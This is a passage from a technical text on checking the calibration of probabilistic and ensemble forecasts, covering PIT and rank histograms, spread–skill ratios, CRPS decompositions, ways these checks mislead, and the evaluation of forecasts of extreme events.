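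The shape of the PIT histogram matters because a single measure of calibration error may not distinguish too much spread from too little. *TORNADO* (2026) compares generative models that forecast a simulated turbulent flow. Two of the competing models had similar calibration errors, but one had a bell-shaped PIT histogram, which indicates too much spread, and the other had a U-shaped one, which indicates too little.

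### Interval coverage

The *coverage* of a prediction interval is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. An evaluator can read the coverage of central intervals from the PIT histogram. The middle column above shows the coverage of each forecast's 80% interval. When the forecast's spread is half what it should be, that interval contains only 47.8% of outcomes.

Good coverage at one level does not guarantee good coverage at another. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery checked 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border. One method issued normal distributions. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%, so they were too wide. An evaluator who checked only the 90% level would have missed this.

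The simplest interval for an ensemble runs from its lowest member to its highest. If an ensemble of M members is calibrated, this range misses the outcome with probability 2/(M + 1), so its coverage is (M − 1)/(M + 1), as *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) notes. The coverage is 80% for nine members and 96% for fifty.

Liu and colleagues used this to test eleven video world models, which generate possible continuations of a video. Each model received 200 recordings from a car's front camera and generated 16 continuations of each. The same software then measured quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead in both the generated and the real videos. To keep the comparison fair, they first passed the real video through the model's own compression and decompression, so that it had the same visual artefacts.

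If the forecasts were calibrated, the real outcome would have fallen outside the range of the 16 samples in 11.8% of cases. It fell outside in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. Bias and too little spread can both cause this. Five models had a significant bias in the distance to the vehicle ahead, with some generating distances that were too short and others too long.

### Probabilistic and marginal calibration

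Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery call forecasts *probabilistically calibrated* if their PIT values are uniform. Forecasts are *marginally calibrated* if the average of the predictive distributions matches the distribution of the outcomes. "Marginal" here refers to averaging over the archive, not to forecasts for a single place. For a weather model, marginal calibration means that the climate of its forecasts matches the real climate.

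To check marginal calibration, an evaluator takes many thresholds and calculates the average forecast probability of an outcome at or below each one. The evaluator then subtracts the observed share of outcomes at or below that threshold. A *marginal calibration plot* shows this difference against the threshold and should stay near zero. The table gives points on this plot for a simulated climate, where each day's mean is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the outcome varies around that mean with standard deviation 1.

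| Forecast | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct mean, half the spread | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Correct spread, 0.5 too high | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Correct spread, mean with the wrong sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last forecaster predicts a cold day whenever a warm one is likely, and a warm day whenever a cold one is likely. These forecasts have a perfect marginal calibration plot because they contain the right mixture of warm and cold days. But their PIT histogram is strongly U-shaped, with 57% of outcomes in the two outer tenths instead of 20%. Forecasts can also have uniform PIT values but fail the marginal check because their average is too wide.

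### Comparing spread with error

The *spread–skill ratio* compares an ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. Suppose the outcome Y and the M members are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The error of the ensemble mean X̄ is

Y − X̄ = (Y − μ) − (X̄ − μ).

The first part has variance σ² and the second σ²/M, so the expected squared error is σ²(M + 1)/M. The variance among the members, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator, has expected value σ². An evaluator averages both quantities over the archive and takes square roots. For a calibrated ensemble, the RMSE of the mean should therefore be √((M + 1)/M) times the spread, which gives

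spread–skill ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMSE.

Price and colleagues used this formula for GenCast. The ratio should be close to 1. A lower value suggests too little spread, and a higher value suggests too much. The correction factor is 1.22 for two ensemble members, 1.05 for ten and 1.01 for fifty.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* corrects for ensemble size differently, by subtracting the members' variance divided by M from the squared error. Both corrections give 1 for a calibrated ensemble, but they give different values for uncalibrated ones. If a two-member ensemble has the correct mean and half the correct spread, the first correction gives 0.58 and the second gives 0.50. An infinitely large ensemble from the same model would also get 0.50, so the second correction is better for comparing ensembles of different sizes.

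Bias lowers the ratio of spread to error because it increases only the error. A large ensemble with the correct spread and a bias of half a standard deviation has a ratio of 0.89. Errors in the observations also lower the ratio, as *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) points out.

The spread is worth checking separately because moderate errors in it have little effect on the CRPS. A formula in *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) implies that, for unbiased, normally distributed forecasts with the same RMSE, the CRPS is only 1.1% worse at a spread–skill ratio of 0.8 than at a ratio of 1.

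Evaluators can also calculate the spread–skill ratio for a derived quantity, such as the average over the whole map. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026) made ensembles from single-forecast AI weather models by adding random noise to the networks' weights. For one model, two ways of adding the noise tied on CRPS skill ten days ahead, but for the map average, the first had a ratio of about 1.8 and the second about 0.8. They chose the second because the first moved whole maps up or down together by too much.

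The overall ratio can be 1 even when forecasts have too much spread in some places and too little in others. *Xaurora* (2026), which presents a generative weather model, therefore groups grid points into 14 bins by spread and compares spread with error in each bin.

Liu and colleagues use a "spread ratio", which differs from the spread–skill ratio. It is the average distance between members divided by the average distance from a member to the outcome. Both distances appear in the fair CRPS. The spread ratio also equals 1 for a calibrated ensemble, but it is less sensitive to errors in spread. For an unbiased normal forecast with half the correct spread, it is 0.63, while the spread–skill ratio is 0.50. It cannot exceed about 1.41 for an unbiased normal forecast, however wide the forecast is. The best of the eleven video models had a spread ratio of 0.79, which would correspond to a spread–skill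 ratio of about 0.67 under the same assumptions.

### Bins and tests of uniformity

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast has an uneven histogram when there are few cases. With ten members and 100 independent cases, each of the 11 bins should contain 9.1 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9, so counts of 6 and 12 are unremarkable. In *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, Bröcker (2008) suggests replacing each count in the plot with its probability under a calibrated forecast.

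Using fewer bins also makes random variation less likely to be mistaken for miscalibration. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, had more than 15 statisticians judge whether 432 histograms looked uniform. A simple rule based on the average squared deviation from a flat histogram reproduced about four in five of their judgements. Using this rule, Heinrich estimated that with 100 cases, people would wrongly reject a perfect forecast about 5% of the time with five bins, but about a third of the time with nine.

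These numbers are well below the usual M + 1 bins. Heinrich recommends a maximum of about ten, and fewer for small archives. Two bins are never enough because they can't show errors in spread. To use any number of bins, an evaluator can replace each rank r with

(r − 1 + U)/(M + 1),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This spreads the ranks evenly over the range from 0 to 1, and it also lets an evaluator compare ensembles of different sizes using the same bins.

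Formal tests are more objective than visual judgement. The chi-square test sums the squared differences between the observed and expected bin counts, each divided by the expected count. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses it alongside several tests that need no bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and that of a uniform distribution. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, so it detects errors in the tails better. The Berkowitz test transforms the PIT values so that they should follow a standard normal distribution, then checks their mean, variance and correlation between successive cases. The tests of uniformity normally assume that cases are independent, but neighbouring grid points are not independent.

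Heinrich advises using all M + 1 ranks in formal tests, because merging them discards information. But merging can help the chi-square test detect a smooth fault. For example, a rank histogram might have a mild U shape, twice as high at the edges as in the middle. With 200 independent cases, 50 members and a 5% false alarm rate, the test detects this fault about 61% of the time using five bins, but only about 25% of the time using all 51 ranks. Using 51 bins makes the signal slightly stronger, but it also adds much more random variation, which makes the signal harder to detect.

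A test for a single fault avoids this choice. Liu and colleagues tested for bias using the average PIT value, which should be 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(1/(12n)) for n independent cases.

### Splitting the CRPS into three parts

A histogram can show what kind of miscalibration a set of forecasts has, but not how much it worsens the score or how informative the forecasts are. Splitting the mean score into components helps measure both.

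Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and 10% on the rest. It actually rains on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Her mean Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who says 50% every day. Replacing her 90% and 10% with the observed 70% and 30% would lower it to 0.21. The score therefore splits as

0.25 = 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25.

The first term is *miscalibration*, how much recalibrating her forecasts would improve their score. The second is *discrimination*, how much the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant 50% forecast. The third is *uncertainty*, the score of the constant forecast. Her forecasts contain useful information that recalibration would recover, even though their score makes them seem worthless.

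The same method works for the CRPS, but recalibration is harder when every forecast is different. Each distribution then has only one outcome, and the best recalibrated version would put all its probability on that outcome. The recalibrated CRPS would be zero, and the whole original score would count as miscalibration. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) prevent this by preserving the order of the forecasts. If one forecast is higher than another at every quantile, its recalibrated version can't be lower at any quantile. Among the sets of distributions that satisfy this condition, they choose the one with the lowest mean CRPS. The original forecasts and a constant climatological forecast both satisfy it, so neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

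The size of the terms depends heavily on the method. Arnold and colleagues compared several methods on one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, which had a mean CRPS of 0.75 and an uncertainty term of 1.21.

| Method | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Each distinct forecast recalibrated separately | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Order-preserving recalibration | 0.34 | 0.80 |
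| Each quantile level separately | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Each threshold separately | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach's method, based on the rank histogram | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Miscalibration and discrimination terms are only comparable between forecasts whose scores were split by the same method. Hersbach's method is common for ensembles, but its discrimination term can be negative. Recalibrating on the same outcomes used for scoring can make forecasts look more informative than they are. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) recalibrates on separate data instead, although this may produce small negative miscalibration values.

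Splitting a score into miscalibration and discrimination can show whether a weaker forecast lacks information or only needs recalibrating. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) applied this split to a squared error that emphasises extreme values. Most models had similar discrimination, and their scores differed mainly because of miscalibration.

Liu and colleagues used a similar idea to measure how informative the video models' forecasts were. LTX-2.5 had worse coverage than Cosmos3-Edge, with 50% of outcomes falling outside its samples, against 44%. But it made much better use of the preceding video, with a CRPS skill of 0.30 relative to a climatological forecast, against 0.06 for Cosmos3-Edge.

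### Training a model for coverage

In principle, training on a strictly proper score should produce a calibrated model. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2026) had success with this in a small test in *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. They trained a network to estimate the current state of a chaotic system from noisy observations that were consistent with two possible states. When trained on the energy score, the network produced ensembles with both correct peaks, even with ten members. The same network trained on the error of the ensemble mean missed at least one of them.

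Calibration is harder to check in larger problems. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, such as those from an MRI scanner. It introduces a loss that measures coverage directly and needs only samples.

For each measurement, they choose a reference image and calculate the share of samples closer to the reference than the true image is. This share serves as a PIT value, so it should be uniform over many measurements. The loss is the squared gap between its cumulative distribution and the uniform one, summed over all levels.

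Errors for different measurements can cancel out in the average. Suppose two measurements are equally common, and the share is below one half in 70% of cases for the first and 30% for the second. The average is 50%, as it should be. With a different reference image for each measurement, the figures might be 60% and 40%, which also average 50%. But using the original reference for the first measurement and the new one for the second gives 70% and 40%, which average 55% and reveal the error. Remy and colleagues therefore split the measurements at random into two groups, choose references differently in each, and repeat this many times. They prove that, under mild conditions, the ideal version of the loss is zero only if the model has learned the true distribution.

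They tested the loss on three imaging problems, starting from diffusion models that were all overconfident. They added either the new loss, the energy score, or the average CRPS to the usual diffusion loss and continued training. They measured calibration with a separate score, Mira, which is about 0.67 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one. All three losses worked for a fluid-flow problem. For reconstructing an object from scattered waves, the model trained with the new loss scored 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the energy score and 0.57 for the CRPS.

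The results for MRI were less clear. Only the new loss gave a calibrated Mira score, but the energy score gave a lower coverage error. The improvement also depended on the number of denoising steps. Training used 20, and with 100 or 500 the model's Mira score was worse than without the new loss. Remy and colleagues suspect that the model had partly learned to compensate for the inaccuracy of using only 20 steps, so its calibration needs to be rechecked whenever the number of steps changes.

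## Where rank histograms and spread checks mislead

A calibrated ensemble has a flat rank histogram and a spread–skill ratio of 1, but so do some bad forecasts. Opposite errors can cancel when an evaluator pools many cases. The checks can also point to the wrong fault, such as too little spread when the problem is a bias that changes with the season.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated days. Each day has its own μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the day's outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Here μ represents everything anyone could know about the day in advance. Over all days, the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 2.

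The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. The last forecaster, from Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. One student's forecasts are 0.5 too high, another's are 0.5 too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

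| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |

All four forecasters had essentially flat PIT histograms, and the coverage of their 50% and 90% intervals was close to correct. The ideal forecaster still ranked clearly first on both scores.

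The climatological forecaster's flat histogram correctly indicates that its forecasts are calibrated, although they are vague. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster are wrong every day, but their histograms are also flat because their errors cancel.

The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. When the extra copy is shifted up, the forecast median is μ + 0.5, and 69% of outcomes fall below it. When the copy is shifted down, the median is μ − 0.5, and 31% fall below it. The average is 50%, the correct share for a median. The errors also cancel at every other level p. If the p-quantile of the upward blend is μ + x, that of the downward blend is μ + x − 1, because the downward blend is the upward one shifted down by 1. The true probabilities below these two values are Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Their average is the upward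 blend's distribution function at μ + x, which is p by definition.

The errors of Hamill's three students cancel almost as well.

| Student | Lowest tenth | Middle 80% | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too high | 21.7% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 too low | 3.7% | 74.5% | 21.7% |
| Right centre, too wide | 4.8% | 90.4% | 4.8% |
| All three together | 10.1% | 79.8% | 10.1% |

The two biased students together give a U-shaped histogram, and the third gives a hump that fills the middle. In general, the probability of a PIT value of p or less is

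⅓ [Φ(z + ½) + Φ(1.3z) + Φ(z − ½)],

where z is the standard normal quantile at level p. Gneiting and colleagues found that this never differs from p by more than 0.0032. With 10,000 cases, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level needs a gap of about 0.0136, more than four times as large.

A marginal calibration plot does show that both of these forecasters are miscalibrated. The average of the unfocused forecaster's distributions has variance 2.5, and the average of Hamill's has variance 2.4, while the outcomes have variance 2. But the plot doesn't distinguish the climatological forecaster from the ideal one, since both are marginally calibrated. An evaluator needs a measure of sharpness or a proper score to tell them apart.

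Mitchell (2008), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, objected that the example is unrealistic for time series and that existing methods can distinguish the competing forecasters in a more realistic one. The simulation draws μ independently each day, whereas real weather and economic conditions tend to persist. If μ had a correlation of 0.8 between successive days, the outcomes would have a correlation of 0.4, and the climatological forecaster's PIT values would have roughly the same correlation. The ideal forecaster's PIT values would still be independent, so a test for correlation between successive values could distinguish the two. The test would not help with Hamill's forecaster, whose errors on successive days are unconnected because the student is chosen at random. Mitchell's objection is a good reason to check PIT values for correlation as well as uniformity, but it doesn't make a flat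 histogram sufficient.

### A U shape without too little spread

Evaluators usually read a U-shaped histogram as a sign of too little spread. Hamill pointed out that *conditional bias*, a bias that depends on the situation, can produce the same shape.

Suppose an ensemble has the correct spread of 1 °C but is 1 °C too warm in summer and 1 °C too cold in winter. If each season makes up half the archive, 20% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution and 20% in the highest. An unbiased ensemble with about two-thirds of the correct spread would give the same figures. The spread–skill ratio of 0.71 also suggests too little spread, and the average bias over the year is zero because the seasonal biases cancel.

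A developer who trusted these checks might multiply the spread by 1.41. The ratio would then be exactly 1 and the histogram much closer to flat, with 10.5% of outcomes in each outer tenth. But the CRPS would improve only from 0.84 to 0.81 °C, whereas removing the bias in each season would lower it to 0.56 °C.

Observation errors also push outcomes towards the edges of the histogram. The ensemble members are forecasts of the true temperature, but the evaluator ranks a measurement that includes the instrument's error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and a perfect one-day forecast has a spread of 0.5 °C, each outer tenth of the histogram will contain 18% of the measurements instead of 10%. For a perfect ten-day forecast with a spread of 3 °C, each will contain 10.3%. An evaluator who ignored measurement error could conclude that the model's spread is too small at one day and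 about right by ten days.

To make the comparison fair, the evaluator can add a random draw from the measurement-error distribution to each member before ranking. For the spread–skill comparison, Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, subtract the variance of the measurement error from the squared error of the ensemble mean. In the one-day example, this correction raises the ratio from 0.71 to 1. Both corrections require knowing the size of the measurement error. If the evaluator assumed 0.3 °C instead of 0.5 °C, the ratio would rise only to 0.78.

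### A slope without bias

A sloping histogram normally suggests forecasts that are too high or too low, but it can also arise by chance when successive cases are correlated. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated series of 1,000 time steps in which each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise. The outcomes and ensemble members followed the same process, so the ensemble was reliable, but one of the resulting histograms still had a pronounced slope.

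Random variation makes a histogram of independent data jagged. When the data are correlated, the outcome can stay on one side of the ensemble for many steps, which adds cases to neighbouring ranks and gives the histogram a smooth slope. An average of 1,000 values with this correlation is only about as precise as an average of 176 independent values, so chance can tilt the histogram more than twice as far as it would with 1,000 independent cases.

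Marzban and colleagues acknowledge that their example is extreme. When they repeated the simulation 20 times and drew a box for each rank to show how much its count varied, the boxes were consistent with a flat histogram. Real weather can't be repeated, so for forecasts at 90 US weather stations they estimated this variation with a block bootstrap, resampling whole seasons from 19 years of data.

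Even perfect forecasts can have dependent ranks. A ten-day forecast issued every morning shares nine of its ten days with the next one, and an unexpected storm during those days can affect the errors of both. Gneiting and colleagues note that the PIT values of ideal k-step-ahead forecasts can be dependent at lags up to k − 1. Flatness tests that assume independence will reject good ensembles too often. Hamill's solution is to use only cases far enough apart in time and space. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) instead modifies the tests to allow for dependence, which avoids discarding most of the archive.

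### A spread–skill ratio of 1

*WeatherBench 2* describes the spread–skill ratio as only a first-order test of calibration. The ratio compares two averages, so it can be perfect even when the spread is wrong in every case.

Suppose half of all days are calm and half are stormy. Outcomes have a standard deviation around the ensemble mean of 1 on calm days and 3 on stormy days, so the average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The table compares three large ensembles with normal distributions and the correct mean. The first has the right spread each day, the second always has a spread of √5, or 2.24, and the third has a spread of 3 on calm days and 1 on stormy days.

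| Ensemble | Spread–skill ratio | 90% interval coverage, calm days | 90% interval coverage, stormy days | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spread | 1 | 90% | 90% | 1.13 |
| Constant spread | 1 | almost 100% | 78% | 1.21 |
| Spreads reversed | 1 | almost 100% | 42% | 1.39 |

A sailor using the third ensemble would feel safest on the most dangerous days, but the overall ratio gives no hint of this.

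Grouping cases by forecast spread, as *Xaurora* does with grid points, would expose the reversed ensemble, because the cases with the largest spread would have the smallest errors. Multiplying every spread by the same number can't fix this. But the grouping would miss the constant ensemble's problem, because its spread is the same every day and all its cases fall into one group, where the ratio is 1. To find the problem, the evaluator has to separate calm days from stormy ones using information other than the spread.

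Grouping by spread also works poorly for small ensembles. With ten members, the estimated variance of a normal distribution has a typical random error of 47%. By chance, some well-calibrated forecasts therefore fall into the lowest-spread group, where their errors look too large for their spread, and others fall into the highest-spread group, where their errors look too small.

### Forecasts that exaggerate

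Dirkson and Buehner describe a less obvious way for errors to cancel. They write the expected difference between an ensemble's variance and the squared error of its mean, after correcting for ensemble size, as

−(bias)² + (excess variance) − 2 × (excess covariance).

The excess variance is the variance of a single member over the archive minus the variance of the truth. The excess covariance is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. All three terms are zero for a reliable ensemble, but they can also sum to zero when each is nonzero.

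In one of their simulations, the truth has variance 1 and each member has variance 4. Two members have covariance 3.3, while a member and the truth have covariance 1.8. The excess variance is 4 − 1 = 3, and twice the excess covariance is 2 × (3.3 − 1.8) = 3, so the spread matches the error. With 50 members and 100,000 cases, the rank histogram was also flat. Even the miscalibration term in Hersbach's decomposition of the CRPS was close to zero for ensembles of this kind.

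These forecasts are too far from normal. When the ensemble mean is 3 °C above or below normal, the truth is on average only about 1.6 °C from normal in the same direction. The outcome therefore ranks low in warm forecasts, high in cold ones, and near the middle in those close to normal, and together these ranks fill the histogram evenly.

Multiplying the ensemble mean by 0.54 would reduce the standard deviation of its error from 0.84 to 0.15 °C. A developer who looked only at the histogram and the spread–skill comparison would see no reason to make this correction.

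Tuning an ensemble to pass these checks can also make it worse. In another simulation, Dirkson and Buehner gave the members a bias of −0.3 and enough extra variance that the spread–error comparison did not reveal the bias. They suggest that real ensembles could have the same problem if developers increase the spread to make up for a bias.

They recommend reporting three simple statistics for each place and lead time. Two are the differences in mean and variance between members and truth, and the third is the difference between the correlation of two members and the correlation of a member with the truth. In the exaggerated forecasts, the fourfold variance would be obvious. These statistics are enough for normal distributions, but they can miss errors in the shape of other distributions.

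Marzban and colleagues propose a graph for a similar purpose. It shows the difference between the quantiles of each member's forecasts and those of the outcomes over the whole archive. An earlier version of their article advised abandoning rank histograms in favour of this graph. They withdrew the advice because the graph compares the climate of the forecasts with the real climate, while the histogram checks the ensemble's spread around each forecast.

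### Flat histograms at every location

A rank histogram for one location contains no information about other locations, so shuffling the members separately at each location, as in the earlier example of two towns, leaves every local histogram unchanged.

Suppose the temperatures in two towns each have a standard deviation of 1 and a true correlation of 0.8, but a forecast that is correct for each town treats them as independent. The rank histogram for each town is flat. For the sum of the two temperatures, 17% of outcomes fall in each outer tenth of the forecast distribution, which gives a U-shaped histogram. For the difference, only 0.2% do, which gives a steep hump. The forecast has too little spread for the sum and too much for the difference, and no adjustment of the spread for each town would fix both.

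Errors of this kind occur in current AI weather ensembles. Adamov and colleagues, who add random noise to the weights of existing networks, measured the spread–skill ratio of ten-day forecasts in two ways.

| Network | Ratio at single grid points | Ratio for the map average |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.08 | 3.2 |
| AIFS | 1.11 | 2.5 |

At single grid points, both ensembles look well calibrated. But each member keeps one set of altered weights for the whole forecast, which pushes its entire map in one direction at every step, so the members' map averages drift apart far more than their errors justify. Drawing new noise partway through barely helped AIFS, whose ratio of spread to error for the map average fell from 2.54 to 2.50. A user who needs the temperature in one city might never notice, but forecasts of global or continental averages would be much too uncertain.

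### Ranking whole maps and paths

An evaluator can also make a rank histogram for many quantities at once by using a *pre-rank function*, which turns a whole map or path into one number. The evaluator applies it to every member and to the outcome, then ranks the outcome's number among those of the members. If the outcome and the members are exchangeable, the histogram is flat for any pre-rank function that treats them alike.

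One early choice, the *multivariate rank*, counts how many of the M + 1 maps are at or below the given map at every point, including the map itself. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, tested it on 10,000 simulated cases with 19 ensemble members and independent, normally distributed quantities. When the ensemble had half the correct spread, only the upper half of the histogram showed a problem with five quantities, and the histogram looked nearly flat with 15. The histogram for an ensemble with twice the correct spread also looked nearly flat.

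The method fails because two maps rarely have a clear order. The probability that a given map is no higher than another at all 15 independent points is 1 in 32,768. In nearly 99% of cases, none of the 20 maps is below any other at every point. Every map then has a count of 1, and random tie-breaking determines the outcome's rank. The resulting histogram is flat and contains almost no information about the forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that larger ensembles do not solve the problem.

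They proposed two alternatives. The *average rank* is a map's rank at each point, averaged over all points. Its histogram for the underdispersed ensemble had the same clear U shape with 15 quantities as with three. The *band depth* measures how close a map is to the middle of the ensemble, averaged over all points. Its histograms must be read differently. An outcome far from the middle gets a low rank whether it is too high or too low, so too many low ranks can mean either too little spread or a bias.

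Each alternative misses some errors. In one test, the true correlation between time points alternated between being above and below the forecast correlation as the gap between them grew. The average-rank histogram was flat because the errors cancelled, while the band-depth histogram showed a problem. In another test, the forecast correlations were too weak at short gaps and too strong at long ones. The average-rank histogram suggested too much correlation and the band-depth histogram too little, so each reflected only part of the error.

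Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also used real temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport, covering the next three days in 12 steps. They corrected the bias and spread of ECMWF's ensemble separately at each step, which made the 12 ordinary histograms nearly flat. They then compared three ways of modelling the dependence between steps, a choice the ordinary histograms could not have guided because each covers only one step. Treating the forecast errors at different steps as independent gave a U-shaped average-rank histogram. Copying the dependence from the original ensemble improved it. Drawing the errors from a joint normal distribution fitted to the previous 50 days gave the flattest histograms.

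Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, argue for simpler pre-rank functions that each check one property. Examples are the average of a map, the variance across its points, and the share of points above a threshold. For dependence, they use the typical squared difference between values at points a fixed distance apart, divided by the variance across the map. An evaluator might also score derived quantities like these with the CRPS, and a misshapen histogram for any of them can be interpreted directly.

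One test used simulated maps of 30 by 30 points, including forecasts that wrongly stretched patterns by a quarter in one direction. Of the functions shown, only one designed to compare variation in different directions detected the stretching, so an evaluator who had not thought of that fault would have missed it. Using many functions reduces this risk, but with enough histograms, some will look uneven by chance.

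A pre-rank function can also be sensitive to errors without distinguishing between them. When Allen and colleagues used the energy score as the pre-rank function, almost every kind of error produced a similar histogram. The energy score would suit a formal test of whether anything is wrong, but it would not help a developer work out what to fix.

### When tuning for the CRPS bends the histogram

Bröcker points out that an ensemble tuned to minimize the CRPS need not have a flat rank histogram. In the quantile form of the score, each sorted member represents an equal share of the quantile levels, and the expected score is best when each member sits at the middle of its share.

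A ten-member ensemble is CRPS-optimal when its members are the 5%, 15%, …, 95% quantiles of the true distribution. The outcome then falls below the lowest member 5% of the time, above the highest 5% of the time, and in each gap between neighbours 10% of the time. A flat histogram would have 9.1% in each of the 11 bins, so the ensemble looks slightly overdispersed even though its members are optimal for the score.

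Ten random draws from the true distribution have a flat rank histogram but a worse expected CRPS than ten quantiles chosen to minimize it. The draws' expected CRPS is 10% above that of the full distribution, while the quantiles' is only 0.5% above it if the quantity is uniformly distributed.

Most generative models can't place their members this way because each member is an independent draw. If a developer tunes the spread of such a model to the ordinary CRPS with ten members, the best-scoring spread for a normal distribution is 0.83 times the correct one, which produces a U-shaped histogram. Tuning to the ordinary CRPS can therefore make the ends of the histogram too high or too low, depending on how the members are chosen. The fair CRPS removes this conflict between the best score and a flat histogram for independent draws, but a flat histogram is the wrong target for deliberately chosen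 quantiles.

### Splitting the archive

When errors cancel across cases, the natural remedy is to split the archive and make a histogram for each part. Separate histograms for summer and winter would reveal the seasonal bias, and one for each student would reveal the errors of Hamill's forecaster. Dirkson and Buehner cite earlier work in which exaggeration became immediately visible when forecasts were split by how extreme the ensemble mean was.

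But splitting cases by the ensemble mean can create false alarms. Suppose a ten-member ensemble is perfectly calibrated but nothing about the weather is predictable, so members and outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. The ensemble mean then varies only by chance. In the tenth of cases with the highest means, the ensemble is on average 0.55 standard deviations too high, and the rank histogram for those cases slopes strongly. With 50 members, the false bias is 0.25 standard deviations. The effect is weaker when the weather is more predictable, because real differences between days account for more of the variation in the mean.

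The false bias appears because the rule for splitting the forecasts uses the members but not the outcome, and so treats the two differently. One solution is to split by something known before the forecast, such as the season or the starting state of the atmosphere. Another is to split by the average of the M members and the outcome together, which keeps the histograms of a calibrated ensemble flat. Splitting by the outcome alone is never safe, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast will seem too low on the days that turned out hottest.

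Splitting the forecasts also leaves fewer cases in each group. With 1,000 independent forecasts in ten groups of 100, random variation can hide a moderate fault or create the appearance of one. Boxes that show the sampling variation help an evaluator avoid overreading the histogram's shape, but they can't reveal errors that cancel within a group.

Calibration can also change over time, for example after a model upgrade. Allen and colleagues monitor it with a running measure of evidence. Before each forecast, they use past ranks to estimate the probability p(r) of each rank r. After the outcome, they calculate (M + 1) × p(r) for the rank that occurred and multiply it into a running product. If the ensemble is calibrated, each factor averages 1, so the product rarely becomes large. At a 5% false alarm rate, they reject calibration once the product reaches 20, and they may stop at any time.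 The false alarm guarantee requires each rank to be uniform given everything known before it, so overlapping ten-day forecasts need special treatment.

A proper score is the best safeguard against faults that no one thought to check for, provided there is a competing forecast to compare with. Without one, the CRPS of 0.61 for Hamill's forecaster is not enough to show a fault, because a perfect forecaster could get the same score in slightly less predictable weather.

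## Judging forecasts of extreme events

Floods, heatwaves and price spikes do far more damage than ordinary conditions, but they barely affect an average score. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the forecast is perfect, thresholds above the 99th percentile contribute only 0.6% of the expected CRPS. If the forecast is right up to the 99th percentile but gives half the correct probability of exceeding any higher value, the expected CRPS rises by less than 0.001%, because the score squares errors in probability and these probabilities are tiny. The log score is more sensitive to such errors, but a handful of unusual cases can then dominate the average.

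### The forecaster's dilemma

Checking forecasts only on days when something extreme happened can make well-calibrated forecasts look biased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an example from retail. When strawberries sell out by midday, managers ask whether the forecast had predicted the rush. If they check only such days, even perfectly calibrated demand forecasts will look too low.

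Suppose a town has a 30% chance of flooding on each of 100 days in every 1,000, and a 1% chance on each of the other 900. It will have about 39 floods in 1,000 days. One forecaster states these chances correctly, and an alarmist forecasts a 100% chance of flooding every day. The table shows their mean Brier scores.

| Forecaster | All 1,000 days | The 39 flood days only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chances | 0.030 | 0.603 |
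| Certain flood every day | 0.961 | 0 |

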